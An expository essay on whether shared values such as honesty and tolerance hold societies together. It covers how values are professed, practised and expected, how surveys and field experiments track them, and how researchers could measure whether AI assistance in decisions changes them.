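# Whether shared human values can still be identified and preserved when AI helps people decide

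## What are shared values, and do they hold societies together?

Shared values are standards of good and bad that most members of a society hold and believe the others hold too. Honesty, fairness, reciprocity and tolerance are the usual examples. Social scientists and politicians have long credited such values with keeping large numbers of strangers together, and tend to return to the idea in troubled times. *The Role of Values for Social Cohesion* (Nowack and Schoderer, 2020), a German Development Institute paper, gives several examples. The British education department issued guidelines on teaching fundamental British values after unverified rumours that Islamists were indoctrinating students in Birmingham. A former German interior minister revived a debate about the country's *Leitkultur*, or core culture. After the electoral violence of 2007 and 2008, Kenya's government tasked a new commission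 with promoting national identity and values.

People and institutions now consult AI systems on decisions that involve honesty or fairness, such as how to word a job reference or which benefit claim to investigate. An outsider can no longer be sure whose standards such a decision reflects, and the advice may gradually change the standards of the people who take it. How much this matters depends on what shared values are and how far they hold a society together.

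### Values, norms and three ways of holding them

A *value* is a lasting standard, applied across situations, by which people judge ends and conduct as good or bad. Nowack and Schoderer separate values from attitudes on this basis, since an attitude has a particular object, such as a person or an event, while a value applies to many. Anger at a minister who lied to parliament is an attitude, whereas honesty is a value because people also expect it of plumbers and spouses. Nobody can observe a value directly, so researchers infer it from what people say or do when they judge something. People also hold several values at once and rank them when they conflict, and this ranked set is called their *value system*. Two friends can both value honesty and still disagree about telling a third that his novel is bad, because one of them ranks kindness above honesty.

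A *norm* is narrower than a value. It is a rule for how to act in a certain kind of situation, and people follow it partly because others do and expect them to. For example, someone selling a used car should mention any accident it was in, and a tradesman should declare his cash income. Both rules are based on honesty, but people can stop following either one and still value honesty. A plumber whose competitors all take untaxed cash may start doing the same and still think it dishonest. People can also obey a rule because they fear the fine, even if they see nothing good in it.

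A *shared value* is one that most members of a society hold and believe the others hold too. Suppose that nearly everyone in a town values honesty but thinks their neighbours are dishonest. Honesty is then a widespread value in the town but, on this definition, not a shared one, and people will distrust each other enough to count their change and ask for everything in writing.

The town also shows why we need to distinguish three ways a value can be shared. People *profess* a value when they say they hold it, *practise* it when they act on it, and *expect* it when they count on others to act on it. A farmer who leaves vegetables and a cash box at the roadside expects honesty. A passer-by who puts in the right money practises it, whether or not they would profess it in a survey. Because people can do one of these without the others, survey answers are poor evidence of conduct, and good conduct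 is poor evidence of what people expect from others. *Value erosion* is a weakening of a shared value in any of the three ways. Whether a given case of erosion is also a loss is a separate, ethical question.

### What counts as AI assistance

*AI assistance* is any use of AI output in a decision for which a human remains responsible. Much of it now comes from *large language models* (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and answer in ordinary language, such as those behind chatbots. The assistance takes several forms, and a car dealer selling a car repaired after an accident could encounter all of them in a week.

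- **Advice.** The dealer asks a chatbot whether she has to tell buyers about the accident. She gets an opinion, perhaps with reasons, and still has to make up her mind.
- **Drafting.** She asks for an advertisement. The draft either mentions the accident or leaves it out, and she may not notice that anyone could have chosen otherwise.
- **Scoring.** Her finance partner runs a buyer's loan application through a system that rates the risk of false statements. The loan officer sees a number, often without the grounds for it.
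- **Delegation.** The dealer lets the system answer buyers' emails and sends what it writes, with little checking or deliberation of her own.

Any advice, draft or score becomes delegation once the person responsible stops examining it. It is then harder to infer that person's values from the decision. For example, an honest advertisement that a dealer never read is little evidence of the dealer's honesty, though it serves the buyer as well as one the dealer had read.

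### What cohesion is, and a way of begging the question

*Social cohesion* here means the trust, solidarity and willingness to cooperate among a society's members. Scholars have drawn the boundaries in many ways. Nowack and Schoderer settle on trust, an inclusive identity and cooperation for the common good, and they count relations between citizens and the state as well as those among citizens. The most detailed scheme comes from the Bertelsmann Foundation, a German funder of social research. Boehnke and Boehnke (2016), in *Do Individual-level Value Preferences Impact Country-level Social Cohesion?*, set out its nine dimensions, which fall into three domains:

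- **Social relations:** people have strong social networks, trust each other, and treat those with different values and lifestyles as equals.
- **Connectedness:** they identify with their society, trust its institutions and feel that they receive fair treatment.
- **Orientation towards the common good:** they feel responsible for others, keep to social rules, and take part in social and political life.

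On the resulting index of 34 countries for 2009–2012, Denmark (1.32) and Norway (1.16) scored highest, and Greece (−1.26) and Romania (−1.28) lowest.

Many older definitions of social cohesion include shared values. *Regimes of Social Cohesion* (Green, Janmaat and Han, 2009) cites French, Canadian and Council of Europe definitions that list them alongside belonging, trust and low crime. Under such definitions, the claim that shared values produce cohesion is true by definition, and no survey could count against it. Green and colleagues therefore object to including any supposed cause in the definition. They also warn against treating cohesion as good without qualification, since a tightly knit society may be insular or may leave its injustices alone for the sake of peace. Testing whether shared values hold societies together requires keeping values out of the definition of cohesion. Even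 the Bertelsmann scheme does not quite do this, because it includes treating people with other lifestyles as equals, which is very close to the value of tolerance.

### Durkheim and Parsons, and the case against them

The classical statement that social order rests on common values goes back to the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), he distinguished two kinds of solidarity. Mechanical solidarity binds people in small traditional societies through likeness, since they do similar work and believe similar things. Organic solidarity arises in industrial societies, where people specialise and depend on each other as the organs of a body do. Durkheim argued that as labour divides, people share fewer beliefs and mutual dependence takes over much of the role of binding them together. Shared belief is therefore only part of his explanation, though people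 often cite him as if it were all of it. He also denied that self-interest and contract could hold a society together alone, because contracts work only where people already believe they have a moral duty to keep promises.

Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist who dominated social theory in the mid-twentieth century, made the claim stronger and more general. He started from a puzzle he found in Hobbes. If people pursue private ends by the most efficient means, and those means are often force and fraud, why is there order at all? Parsons answered that members of a society share a value system. They absorb it as children until it shapes what they want, and it also defines what their roles (parent, doctor, employee) involve. In his account, a cashier gives correct change because she would be ashamed not to, and because her customers, employer and colleagues all expect it of a cashier. In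 the terms used above, Parsons assumed that profession, practice and expectation normally match.

Michael Mann, a British sociologist, tested this assumption in a 1970 article on the social cohesion of liberal democracy. He reviewed published surveys from Britain and the United States and found little consensus on values. Working-class respondents often agreed with the official values when they were stated abstractly but rejected them when the question concerned their own daily life, and many of their answers contradicted each other. Mann concluded that most people comply for pragmatic reasons, either because they see no realistic alternative or because they have never had occasion to compare their own views with the social order as a whole. In his view, only those who share in power need a consistent set of values. Nowack and Schoderer draw on Mann to suggest that a loose commitment to values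 could serve cohesion better than a general consensus, since people strongly committed to different values will fight over them.

Nicholas Abercrombie and Bryan Turner later argued similarly, in a paper summarised in *Ideology and Classes*, that subordinate classes do not necessarily accept the dominant beliefs and that it is mainly the dominant classes who do. They were criticising a Marxist theory that ruling ideas keep workers quiet. But Therborn recounts in *The New Questions of Subjectivity* that Abercrombie, Turner and their co-author Hill saw considerable similarities between that theory and Parsons's common-culture sociology, and rejected both.

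This only partly refutes the premise. Mann's material concerned class, property and political authority, matters on which people's interests diverge, and the same workers and managers may still have agreed about lying and stealing. But it does show that a society can last a long time without its members agreeing on whether its basic arrangements are just, and that assent to abstract statements is a bad measure of agreement.

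The American political philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a society will keep its members' support if they share his liberal principles of justice and know that its institutions follow them, because trust in others' compliance strengthens each person's own commitment. He later came to think that this required too much agreement, since free people will go on disagreeing about God and the good life unless the state forces them to stop. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he relied instead on an *overlapping consensus*, in which citizens endorse the same political principles for reasons drawn from their own outlooks. One citizen might support religious freedom because she believes forced faith is worthless, and another because he believes people should govern their own lives. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which the parties keep only while neither is strong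 enough to win. In an overlapping consensus, each side would stand by the principles even if the balance of power shifted in its favour.

Rawls described how a just and stable society is possible, but he offered no measurements. His idea still helps define a shared value. Two people can share a standard of honesty, one because she thinks God forbids lying and the other because he thinks business runs on trust. A researcher would find disagreement by comparing their reasons, but consensus by comparing the standard itself. Prospect's *The case for working class liberalism* makes a similar argument today, that legitimacy can rest on shared moral principles together with an acceptance that some differences of interest and opinion should remain.

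### Three pathways from values to cohesion

"Values hold society together" can mean several things, which is part of the trouble with the old debate. Nowack and Schoderer separate three causal pathways and review the evidence for each.

On the **being shared** pathway, agreement on values holds a society together, and it hardly matters which values they are. When people see that others share their values, they identify with them and so come to trust them. A nation united in valuing honesty and one united in valuing military prowess would both hold together. There is little direct evidence for this pathway. The main supporting study in the review, by Beugelsdijk and Klasing, compared countries and found somewhat less trust in strangers where people were more polarised. But it measured polarisation using questions on subjects such as government intervention and prostitution, and Nowack and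 Schoderer doubt that views on these subjects are values.

Some values may help hold a society together whether or not others share them, because of what they lead people to do. An honest seller, for example, makes life easier for all buyers, whatever their own values. More studies bear on this pathway. In cross-national data, egalitarian and individualist values both go with higher trust between people. The usual explanation for the individualist result is that collectivism directs trust towards one's own group and away from strangers. Results on cooperation depend on the scale. People from collectivist societies tend to cooperate more in group exercises, but civic and political engagement is higher in individualist societies.

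**Shaping institutions.** Values may also influence which laws and policies a society adopts, and the resulting institutions then create or destroy trust. For example, legislators and voters who value honesty may set up a tax office that accepts most returns and audits a few, and citizens treated this way may come to trust the state. Nowack and Schoderer used data from 63 countries to test whether egalitarian values lead to welfare programmes that cover everyone, rather than means-tested ones, and whether such programmes in turn raise trust.

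The results were modest. Countries one standard deviation higher in egalitarian values had welfare programmes about a quarter of a standard deviation more universal, but this link was not statistically significant (p = 0.111). Countries with more universal programmes had more trust in police, courts and parliament (standardised coefficient 0.296, p = 0.021), but hardly any more trust in other people (0.083, p = 0.533). Welfare policy accounted for only about 12 per cent of the association between egalitarian values and trust in people, and that part could easily be due to chance. The direct association between egalitarian values and trust in institutions was negative, perhaps because people who care about equality judge their institutions more harshly. The sample consisted of whatever countries had data, and the causation could run in either direction, as both authors acknowledge.

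The egalitarianism score combines ratings of six values: equality, social justice, loyalty, responsibility, welfare and honesty. This matters for the running example because honesty appears in this evidence only as part of the score, and nobody can tell from the score how much it contributed.

### The Danish test

The pathway of being shared is the one that public debate usually has in mind, and the most direct test of it comes from Denmark. Breidahl, Holtug and Kongshøj (2018), in *Do Shared Values Promote Social Cohesion?*, analysed a survey of 1,282 adults that Statistics Denmark carried out between October and December 2014. The agency drew the sample from the population register, and 57 per cent responded. The researchers wanted to compare the values that rival schools of political theory recommend as social glue, so they built four indexes from statements with which respondents agreed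 or disagreed:

- **Conservative nationalism:** everyone should follow much the same customs, Christianity should be a compulsory school subject, immigrants should adapt to Danish traditions.
- **Liberal nationalism:** newcomers should feel part of Danish culture, and new citizens should know Danish history and society. This is a nationalism that outsiders can join.
- **Liberal citizenship:** people should vote and take part in associations; women, homosexuals and believers of every faith should have equal rights and freedoms.
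- **Multiculturalism:** a mix of religions is best for a country, Muslim women may wear headscarves at work, other faiths should have the same standing as the Lutheran church.

They then looked at three kinds of trust (in people met for the first time, in ethnic Danes and in immigrants) and three kinds of solidarity, all concerning support for public help. For each index, the table gives the percentage of people scoring above the median who were trusting or solidaristic, followed by the percentage among everyone else. The last column instead compares people who believed "to a high degree" that other Danes shared their values with those who believed it less.

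| | Conservative nationalism | Liberal nationalism | Liberal citizenship | Multi-culturalism | Believe values are shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust strangers | 54 / 72 | 55 / 68 | 64 / 61 | 70 / 57 | 54 / 66 |
| Trust ethnic Danes | 81 / 83 | 81 / 83 | 83 / 81 | 86 / 78 | 79 / 83 |
| Trust immigrants | 47 / 72 | 46 / 72 | 63 / 57 | 75 / 47 | 44 / 66 |
| Public duty to secure living standards | 53 / 61 | 52 / 61 | 60 / 55 | 66 / 51 | 48 / 61 |
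| More help for the worse off, even at higher taxes | 34 / 50 | 37 / 46 | 47 / 38 | 51 / 34 | 33 / 45 |
| Public duty to secure immigrants' living standards | 45 / 69 | 43 / 71 | 61 / 54 | 73 / 44 | 43 / 63 |

The nationalists scored lower on nearly every measure of cohesion, although nationalist theorists promise the most of it. Unsurprisingly, they trusted immigrants less, but they also did not trust ethnic Danes more, the group their theory is about. Multiculturalists trusted ethnic Danes more than other respondents did.

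Some of these gaps reflect age, schooling or party politics. When Breidahl and colleagues controlled for age, education, gender, left-right position and the other indexes, multiculturalism was still positively linked to all six measures of trust and solidarity. Liberal citizenship had weaker positive links to trust in strangers, trust in immigrants and solidarity towards immigrants. Both forms of nationalism were still linked to less trust in immigrants and less solidarity with them, and conservative nationalism was also linked to less support for the worse off. Because the two nationalist indexes overlap heavily (a correlation of 0.635), the researchers also compared conservative nationalists with people who scored high on the liberal index and low on the conservative one. The second group scored higher on five of the six measures, but the difference in trust in ethnic Danes was too small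 to count.

The last column of the table shows how trust varied with the belief that values are shared. The survey asked people how far they believed that other Danes shared their values, and 27 per cent answered to a high degree, 62 per cent to some degree. The first group trusted less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if perceived agreement breeds trust. Much of the gap arises because nationalists were more likely to think their values were common and multiculturalists were less likely to. With the controls, believing in agreement made no reliable difference to trust in strangers or in ethnic Danes, but it still went with slightly less trust in immigrants.

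The belief also had different effects in different groups. Conservative nationalists who thought others agreed with them were more willing to help the worse off than those who did not, as nationalist theory predicts, but still less willing than everyone else. Multiculturalists who thought so trusted strangers less but showed more general solidarity. These effects were small, and a simple rule that agreement produces cohesion would not predict their pattern.

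### What the survey leaves open

The Danish results are correlations from a single point in time, and Breidahl and colleagues say they cannot establish causal direction. Multicultural values might make people more trusting, but it is at least as plausible that trusting people find a mixture of religions less alarming and so agree with multicultural statements. Something else, such as a secure childhood or pleasant neighbours, may also produce both, and controlling for age, education, gender and ideology would not remove its effect. Separating these possibilities would require repeated measurements of the same people or an intervention that changed only their values.

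Nowack and Schoderer suspect that the indexes add up attitudes on particular topics, such as headscarves and school curricula, without measuring the standards people apply across situations. The statements in the liberal citizenship index are also only weakly related to one another. Its reliability coefficient is 0.495, where researchers usually want about 0.7, so its weaker results may be partly due to noise. The question about sharing did not specify what "your values" meant, so one respondent may have thought of Christian holidays and another of paying taxes.

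The survey can only detect the effects of values on which Danes differ, and this limit seems more important for this subject. If nearly all Danes prize honesty, honesty cannot explain why one Dane trusts more than another, even if Danish society would collapse without it. The comparison also misses benefits that everyone shares, since even a dishonest person can safely leave a bicycle unlocked in an honest town. Such widespread agreement is likely in Denmark, which heads the Bertelsmann ranking. The survey therefore weakens the national identity argument considerably, but its results are compatible with Durkheim's view and barely affect the older, vaguer claim about basic honesty and promise-keeping.

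### Which values are the best candidates?

Comparing countries avoids part of that difficulty. Boehnke and Boehnke combined the Bertelsmann scores with four rounds of the European Social Survey, from 2002 to 2008, which measures ten broad types of value defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. People in more cohesive countries gave more weight to benevolence (the welfare of those close to them), universalism (tolerance and concern for everyone's welfare) and self-direction (independent thought and action). People in less cohesive countries gave more weight to security and tradition and, to some extent, power and achievement.

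The researchers also matched each survey round with cohesion scores from earlier and later periods, to see whether values or cohesion came first. Low cohesion seemed to precede a concern with security, which makes sense, since people who cannot rely on their neighbours will want safety. Self-direction more often preceded high cohesion. The differences were small, and Boehnke and Boehnke call the evidence on causation inconclusive. Their models also left out national wealth, an obvious alternative explanation given that the Nordic countries and Romania are at opposite ends of the ranking.

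Across these studies, the evidence is most consistent for *concern for the welfare of others, including their equal standing*. This value is associated with cohesion in the European comparison and with trust between people in the cross-national work on egalitarian values, and the Danish results for equal rights weakly support the same pattern. *Tolerance* is the next best candidate, based on the European universalism scores and the Danish multiculturalism index, though some measures of cohesion already include it.

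The case that *honesty* and *reciprocity* hold societies together is mostly conceptual. Trusting a stranger largely means expecting him to be honest, and people keep cooperating when they expect something in return. A cohesive society is hard to imagine without either value, but these studies did not test them separately. Many scholars also define reciprocity as part of cohesion, and under that definition it can't explain cohesion.

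The evidence is mixed on whether *attachment to a national culture* holds societies together. The Danish findings count against it, as does a cross-national study by Shayo, cited by Breidahl and colleagues, in which national pride was associated with less support for redistribution. Their literature review also includes a Canadian study in which feeling close to the nation increased support for parts of the welfare state, and a comparison of countries by Hjerm and Schnabel in which ethnic conceptions of the nation did so too.

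The role of *tradition, conformity and security* in cohesion is also contested. Across Europe, these values are associated with lower cohesion, but individuals who hold them tend to trust institutions more. *Self-direction* is associated with higher cohesion, although people who value it tend to mistrust institutions.

Some of these disputes may have no general answer. Nowack and Schoderer report Chan and colleagues' view that hierarchy and respect for tradition may well have helped hold together the farming societies of eighteenth-century Europe but would not do the same for an industrial society. If that is right, the values that hold a society together depend partly on how its people make their living, and a list drawn from European surveys of the 2000s can't be assumed to apply to other places or periods.

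## How can one tell whether a society still holds a value?

To tell whether a society still holds a value, a researcher needs surveys to learn what people profess, games and staged situations to see what they practise, and questions about other people to learn what they expect. The researcher also needs at least two measurements, made the same way, to show that anything has changed.

### What people profess

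Researchers usually track a professed value by asking a new random sample the same questions every few years. The World Values Survey (2025), an academic programme more than 40 years old, has done this in over 120 countries. Alexander (2022), in *Tracking the Pulse of the People*, set out a plan to run the survey in South Africa, and the polling firm Ipsos did the fieldwork between October and December 2024. The researchers divided the adult population by province, gender, age, population group and size of community, and drew people at random within these divisions. Interviewers then asked 4,000 of these people more than 200 questions, face to face and in seven languages.

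In some of the survey's questions, people rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable it is to cheat on taxes or to get divorced. In others, they choose up to five qualities that children should learn, from a list that includes hard work, responsibility, unselfishness and obedience.

Such questions measure what people are willing to tell an interviewer, and people like to make a good impression. This *social desirability bias* distorts a trend little if it is equally strong in every decade, but more if the respectable answer itself changes. If tolerant answers rise from 50 to 70 per cent, some of the increase may come from people who have only learned that they should sound tolerant. That would still be a change in the norm about what people may say, but the survey can't distinguish it from a change in what they value.

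The meaning of a question can also vary. A word for obedience may suggest good manners in one language and submission in another, and "cheating on taxes" means something different where officials steal the revenue. Within one country, a word can change meaning over a few decades while the questionnaire stays the same. Respondents may also pick only five qualities for children, so a quality can lose support simply because another has become popular. About 5 per cent of respondents in the seven waves up to 2022 picked more than five anyway, which suggests that interviewers did not apply the rule equally everywhere. Online respondents may now let a chatbot answer for them, a problem large enough to discuss separately.

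Small changes are hard to detect even when everyone answers sincerely. A typical country has about 1,300 respondents, roughly a third of the South African sample. If 80 per cent of them call a practice wrong in one wave, that figure has to change by about three percentage points in the next wave before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

### Why the average is not enough

Reports on changing values usually quote averages, and an average can stay the same while agreement disappears. Suppose everyone in a town rates tax cheating at 3 out of 10. Twenty years later, half the town rates it at 1 and the other half at 5. The average is still 3, but the residents no longer share a standard. The average would also stay at 3 if the change ran the other way, from 1s and 5s to a uniform 3, which would be homogenisation.

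The World Values Survey allows the same comparison between countries. Forty of its questions about values appeared in all seven waves between 1981 and 2022, and the data cover 406,185 people in 76 national cultures. For each question and wave, researchers convert the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, average them within each country, and take the standard deviation of the country averages. If the standard deviation rises from one wave to the next, countries are moving apart on that question.

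Another measure tracks the distance between each country's average and the global median, averaged over all 40 questions. In Albania, for example, the average for teaching children hard work was 0.57 when the global median was 0.55, a distance of 0.02.

Both measures rose, and countries' answers diverged on 27 of the 40 questions. They diverged most on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable and whether children should learn obedience. Between the first and last waves, the standard deviation grew by 141 per cent for homosexuality, 94 per cent for prostitution, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for obedience. In Australia the share who wanted children to learn obedience fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent. Neighbouring countries meanwhile became more alike.

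The overall trend is modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.17 across questions and 0.05 across countries), and on the seven most divisive questions it levelled off after the fifth wave. New countries joining the survey do not fully explain the trend, because the 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s also differed more from one another after the 1990s, though no more in the 2010s than in the 2000s.

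Societies can diverge even while moving in the same direction. Between 2000 and about 2020, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. They converged on another question, as the share who wanted children to learn responsibility rose from 19 to 52 per cent in Hong Kong and fell from 53 to 47 per cent in Canada.

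Growing differences between countries do not show that people within any one country agree less than they used to. Testing that requires measuring how far individuals are from their own country's average, and those data show no general trend. Disagreement has grown in some countries and shrunk in others. The countries whose citizens agree most among themselves tend to differ most from the rest of the world. Swedes and Norwegians have reached more of a consensus on divorce and abortion, and the Chinese and Ghanaians on other values. South Africans and Indians disagree more among themselves, and their national averages are closer to everyone else's. So if cohesion depends on agreement among fellow citizens, we can infer little about cohesion in Sweden or Ghana from a widening gap between them. The divergence between countries also mostly concerns tolerance and personal freedom, so it is much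 weaker evidence about honesty or reciprocity.

Even the spread of answers within a country doesn't show whether disagreement is scattered across the population or divides it into camps. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) measured this division in *Endogenous Partitions*, using about 200 questions from the World Values Survey and its European sister survey. They used an algorithm to sort each country's people into two groups whose members answered as similarly as possible, then calculated how much less two people disagree, on average, when both come from the same group. In the United States, this reduction stayed around 40 per cent from the early 1980s to the late 2010s.

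Sorting Americans by party gave a different result. It reduced disagreement within groups by less than 5 per cent before 2000 and by around 15 per cent in the 2010s. Desmet and colleagues conclude that the camps already existed and the parties came to match them. The main change was in who voted for whom, so anyone judging the country's values by its politics would have overestimated how far those values were diverging.

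### What people practise

Researchers can test whether people act on a value by letting them choose not to. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. In a *trust game*, one player can send money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient decides how much to give back. The amount sent depends largely on what the sender expects of others, and the amount returned measures reciprocity.

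Researchers can test values with games played for real money, and can repeat those games under the same rules for decades. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose significantly between 1956 and 2017. But the stakes are usually small and players know they are being studied, so a person who returns £5 in a laboratory may still hide £5,000 from the tax office. Results also depend on who plays whom. In trust experiments, people have been less trustworthy towards partners of another race or nationality, so a change in who takes part can look like a change in values.

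Field experiments avoid some of these problems because the participants do not know they are taking part. Alain Cohn, an economist at the University of Michigan, and three colleagues reported one in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019). Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. According to The Economist, an assistant would walk into a public building such as a bank, museum or police station, give the wallet, a see-through card case, to an employee at reception, claim to have found it in the street and leave in a hurry. Some of the wallets contained money and some did not. The researchers recorded whether anyone contacted the owner.

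According to the University of Michigan, employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with a small sum. In 38 of the 40 countries they were more likely to report a wallet with money in it. Cohn and his colleagues tried a large sum in only three countries, where employees reported 72 per cent of the wallets, so we cannot compare that rate directly with the worldwide figures.

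The raw reporting rates are a poor measure of honesty. Six in ten of the wallets without money went unreported although there was almost nothing to steal, so many of the employees who didn't report them must have forgotten or not wanted the bother. It is more informative to compare wallets with and without money. Employees reported the ones with money more often, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the cash were their main temptation. Michel Maréchal, one of the researchers, attributes this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as thieves. Concern for the owner, who has more to lose when the wallet contains money, could also explain some of it.

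The experiment tested one kind of honesty among people working behind a desk, some of whom may have worried about a supervisor. It measured honesty only once in each country, so it would have to be repeated to show whether it is rising or falling.

In *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?*, Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues tested surveys by comparing the wallet results with survey answers from the same 40 countries. Reporting rates were markedly higher in countries whose citizens expressed more trust in people generally, or endorsed moral conduct towards people generally. One person's survey answer may be a poor guide to what that person will do, but the errors can partly cancel out in a national average. The wallet results also helped predict economic development and effective government beyond what the surveys could, so they do not simply duplicate the surveys.

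### What people expect of each other

The simplest way to measure expectations is to ask each person whether they consider some conduct wrong and how many out of 100 people in their country would say the same. Researchers can also ask how many people behave that way, since someone may expect others to approve of honesty but still cheat. They then compare the guesses with the real answers, and can pay a bonus for accuracy to discourage careless guessing.

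The wallet experiment found a gap of this kind, because people were more honest than many had expected. The researchers also asked academic economists and members of the public to predict the results, and the University of Zurich reports that many of them expected people to return fuller wallets less often.

A person's guess about others is good evidence of what that person expects, even when the guess is far off. It is harder to know whom they had in mind. "People" may make them think of neighbours or of criminals on the news, so the question should name the group. Some respondents also assume that everyone thinks as they do, and others answer 50 when they have no idea.

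Researchers can also track norms by asking how appropriate people find particular acts in particular situations. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares ratings from 2000 to 2003 with recent ones, using more than 900,000 ratings from up to 26 societies. It reports that people now find more of this everyday behaviour acceptable. Because the ratings record what people themselves approve of, they can be used to check guesses about approval. A change in the ratings may or may not reflect a change in underlying values.

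Suppose 80 per cent of the adults in a town believe it is wrong to exploit someone who trusts you, but on average they think only 40 per cent of their neighbours believe it. By the definition used here, the value is widespread but no longer shared. Four researchers study the town, each using one method.

| Method | What the researcher finds | What it suggests on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Value survey | 80% say exploiting trust is wrong | The value is in good health |
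| Question about others | The average guess is 40% | The value has nearly gone |
| Test purchases of used cars | 55% of sellers mention an accident | Many people are dishonest, or think honesty is for fools |
| Trust game | Few players send money, but most recipients give some back | People are more trustworthy than others think |

Only the trust game reveals the gap by itself, and an example shows why. Suppose a player can send £10, which becomes £30 on arrival, and recipients who hold the value return half while the others return nothing. If 80 per cent return £15, sending the money brings back £12 on average, so it is worthwhile. A player who thinks the figure is 40 per cent expects only £6 back and keeps the £10. The two players then miss a joint gain of £20, even though most recipients would have returned half.

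A researcher would want to confirm this by combining the survey with the question about others, since cautious players might keep their money because they fear any loss. The spread of guesses also matters here. An average guess of 40 per cent could come from a town where everyone guesses 40, or from one where a trusting half guesses 75 and a deeply suspicious half guesses 5.

### A sense of decline is not a decline

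We also should not judge whether a society still holds a value by asking people whether values are in decline, because their answers reflect their beliefs about each other. Mastroianni and Gilbert collected 177 survey questions about whether morality was changing, which pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, most respondents said that morality had declined, and this view was no more common in 2019 than in 1949. In surveys of 354,120 people in 59 other countries, most respondents saw decline on 86 per cent of the questions.

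Mastroianni and Gilbert then tested whether the decline had happened. They found 107 survey questions about current behaviour, such as whether someone had mugged the respondent in the past year or whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a queue. More than 4.4 million Americans had answered these between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in the answers, and the results from other countries were similar. Most of the questions concerned specific acts, and it is hard to see how words like "stranger" or "line" could have changed meaning enough to hide a decline, even if a word like "moral" could have shifted as standards fell.

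Their explanation is that people hear mostly bad things about strangers today, while bad memories fade faster than good ones. If so, the perceived decline should disappear when people lack such news or such memories, and it did. Participants thought the people they knew personally had become better over 15 years, and they saw no decline in the decades before their own birth. Transparent Replications repeated the test about the decades before birth with 533 people and found the same pattern (*Report #10*, 2024). That confirms how people perceive the past but doesn't show whether conduct has changed.

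The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* objects that Mastroianni and Gilbert's statistics hide real change. For example, the share of Americans saying that most people can be trusted fell from about 45 to about 30 per cent over some 50 years. Mastroianni and Gilbert counted this change as negligible because the survey year explains only 0.8 per cent of the variation in the answers.

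The blogger was unsure of his statistics, but a calculation supports him. If the share of trusting people falls evenly from 0.45 to 0.30, the variance of the yearly shares is 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019. The variance of individual yes-or-no answers is 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234, so differences between years account for only about 0.8 per cent of it. The share of trusting people can fall by a third and barely affect this statistic, because people in any single year differ so much from one another.

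The finding that nothing changed is therefore weaker than it sounds. Astral Codex Ten adds that most of the questions cover only 2000 to 2015, and that none concerns sex, religion, hard work or loyalty. People born in 1940 may be right that later generations fall further short of the standards of 1940. This would also explain why people date the decline from about their own birth.

The trust question should be treated separately, however, because it measures what people expect of others. A fall from 45 to 30 per cent is value erosion in expectation, which can happen while conduct stays the same. Mastroianni and Gilbert grouped this question with others about muggings and queues, and so overlooked the same kind of change that happened in the imaginary town.

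Despite these objections, the public's sense of decline is almost no evidence of a real one, because most people reported a decline in every period, whatever was happening to cooperation, crime or the treatment of minorities. The same will be true of polls in which majorities say that AI is making people less honest. Real declines do occur, and repeated measurement can find them. *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization* pools questionnaire studies and finds that students' empathy scores fell between 2009 and 2019. It also cites a fall among American students between 1979 and 2009, well before chatbots were widely used.

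### How to attribute a change to AI

To attribute a change in a society's values to AI, a researcher needs a baseline and a comparison group, and something other than people's own choices must have determined who got an AI assistant. Suppose a survey next year shows that people who use AI assistants care less about honesty than people who don't. The users may be younger or more ambitious, and may have cared less before they started using AI. Comparing everyone today with everyone in 2019 wouldn't isolate the effect of AI either, because much else has changed since then.

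A chain of 200 car dealerships could provide all three. It plans to give its sales staff an AI system that drafts their advertisements and their answers to buyers. A lottery picks 100 branches to get the system in January, and the others get it in July. In December, before anyone has it, researchers ask all the sales staff whether a seller must always mention that a car has been in an accident, and how many of their colleagues would agree. They also send test buyers to see which sellers do mention it. They repeat the survey and the test visits in June and again the following December.

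Suppose 80 per cent of staff in both groups considered disclosure a duty at the start, and by June the figure is 74 per cent in the branches with the system and 78 per cent in those still waiting for it. Something else, perhaps a bad year for sales, accounts for the two-point fall in the waiting branches, and the system accounts for the other four points of the fall in the branches that have it. If that is right, the waiting branches should show a similar extra fall after they get the system in July. The researchers would also compare how much staff ratings of the duty vary. If the average is 8 out of 10 in both groups, but the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1 only in the branches with the system, then the system has made staff views more alike without lowering their average support for the duty.

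To have a good chance of detecting a four-point difference, such a trial needs about 1,800 people in each group, and more if colleagues influence each other. Some staff in the waiting branches will use a chatbot on their own phones, which will make the effect look smaller than it is. The researchers should still compare the branches as the lottery assigned them, because dropping those people would reintroduce self-selection.

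The comparison could still work if the chain rolled out the system region by region without a lottery, but only if the regions would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Several measurements from before the rollout would help to check this. Six months may be too short for a lasting standard to change, and some effects would spread beyond the branches. Once buyers everywhere assume that a machine wrote the advertisement, they may trust all dealers less, including those without the system. To study expectations across a society, researchers would have to vary access between whole towns, which is difficult when anyone with a phone can use a chatbot.

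### The World Values Survey's current wave

The last complete wave of the World Values Survey provides an unplanned baseline. It ran from 2017 to 2022, so nearly all its interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. According to the European Values Study, its sister survey, the wave closed in April 2024 with a final update that included Indian data from 2023. The two surveys' joint dataset covers more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions.

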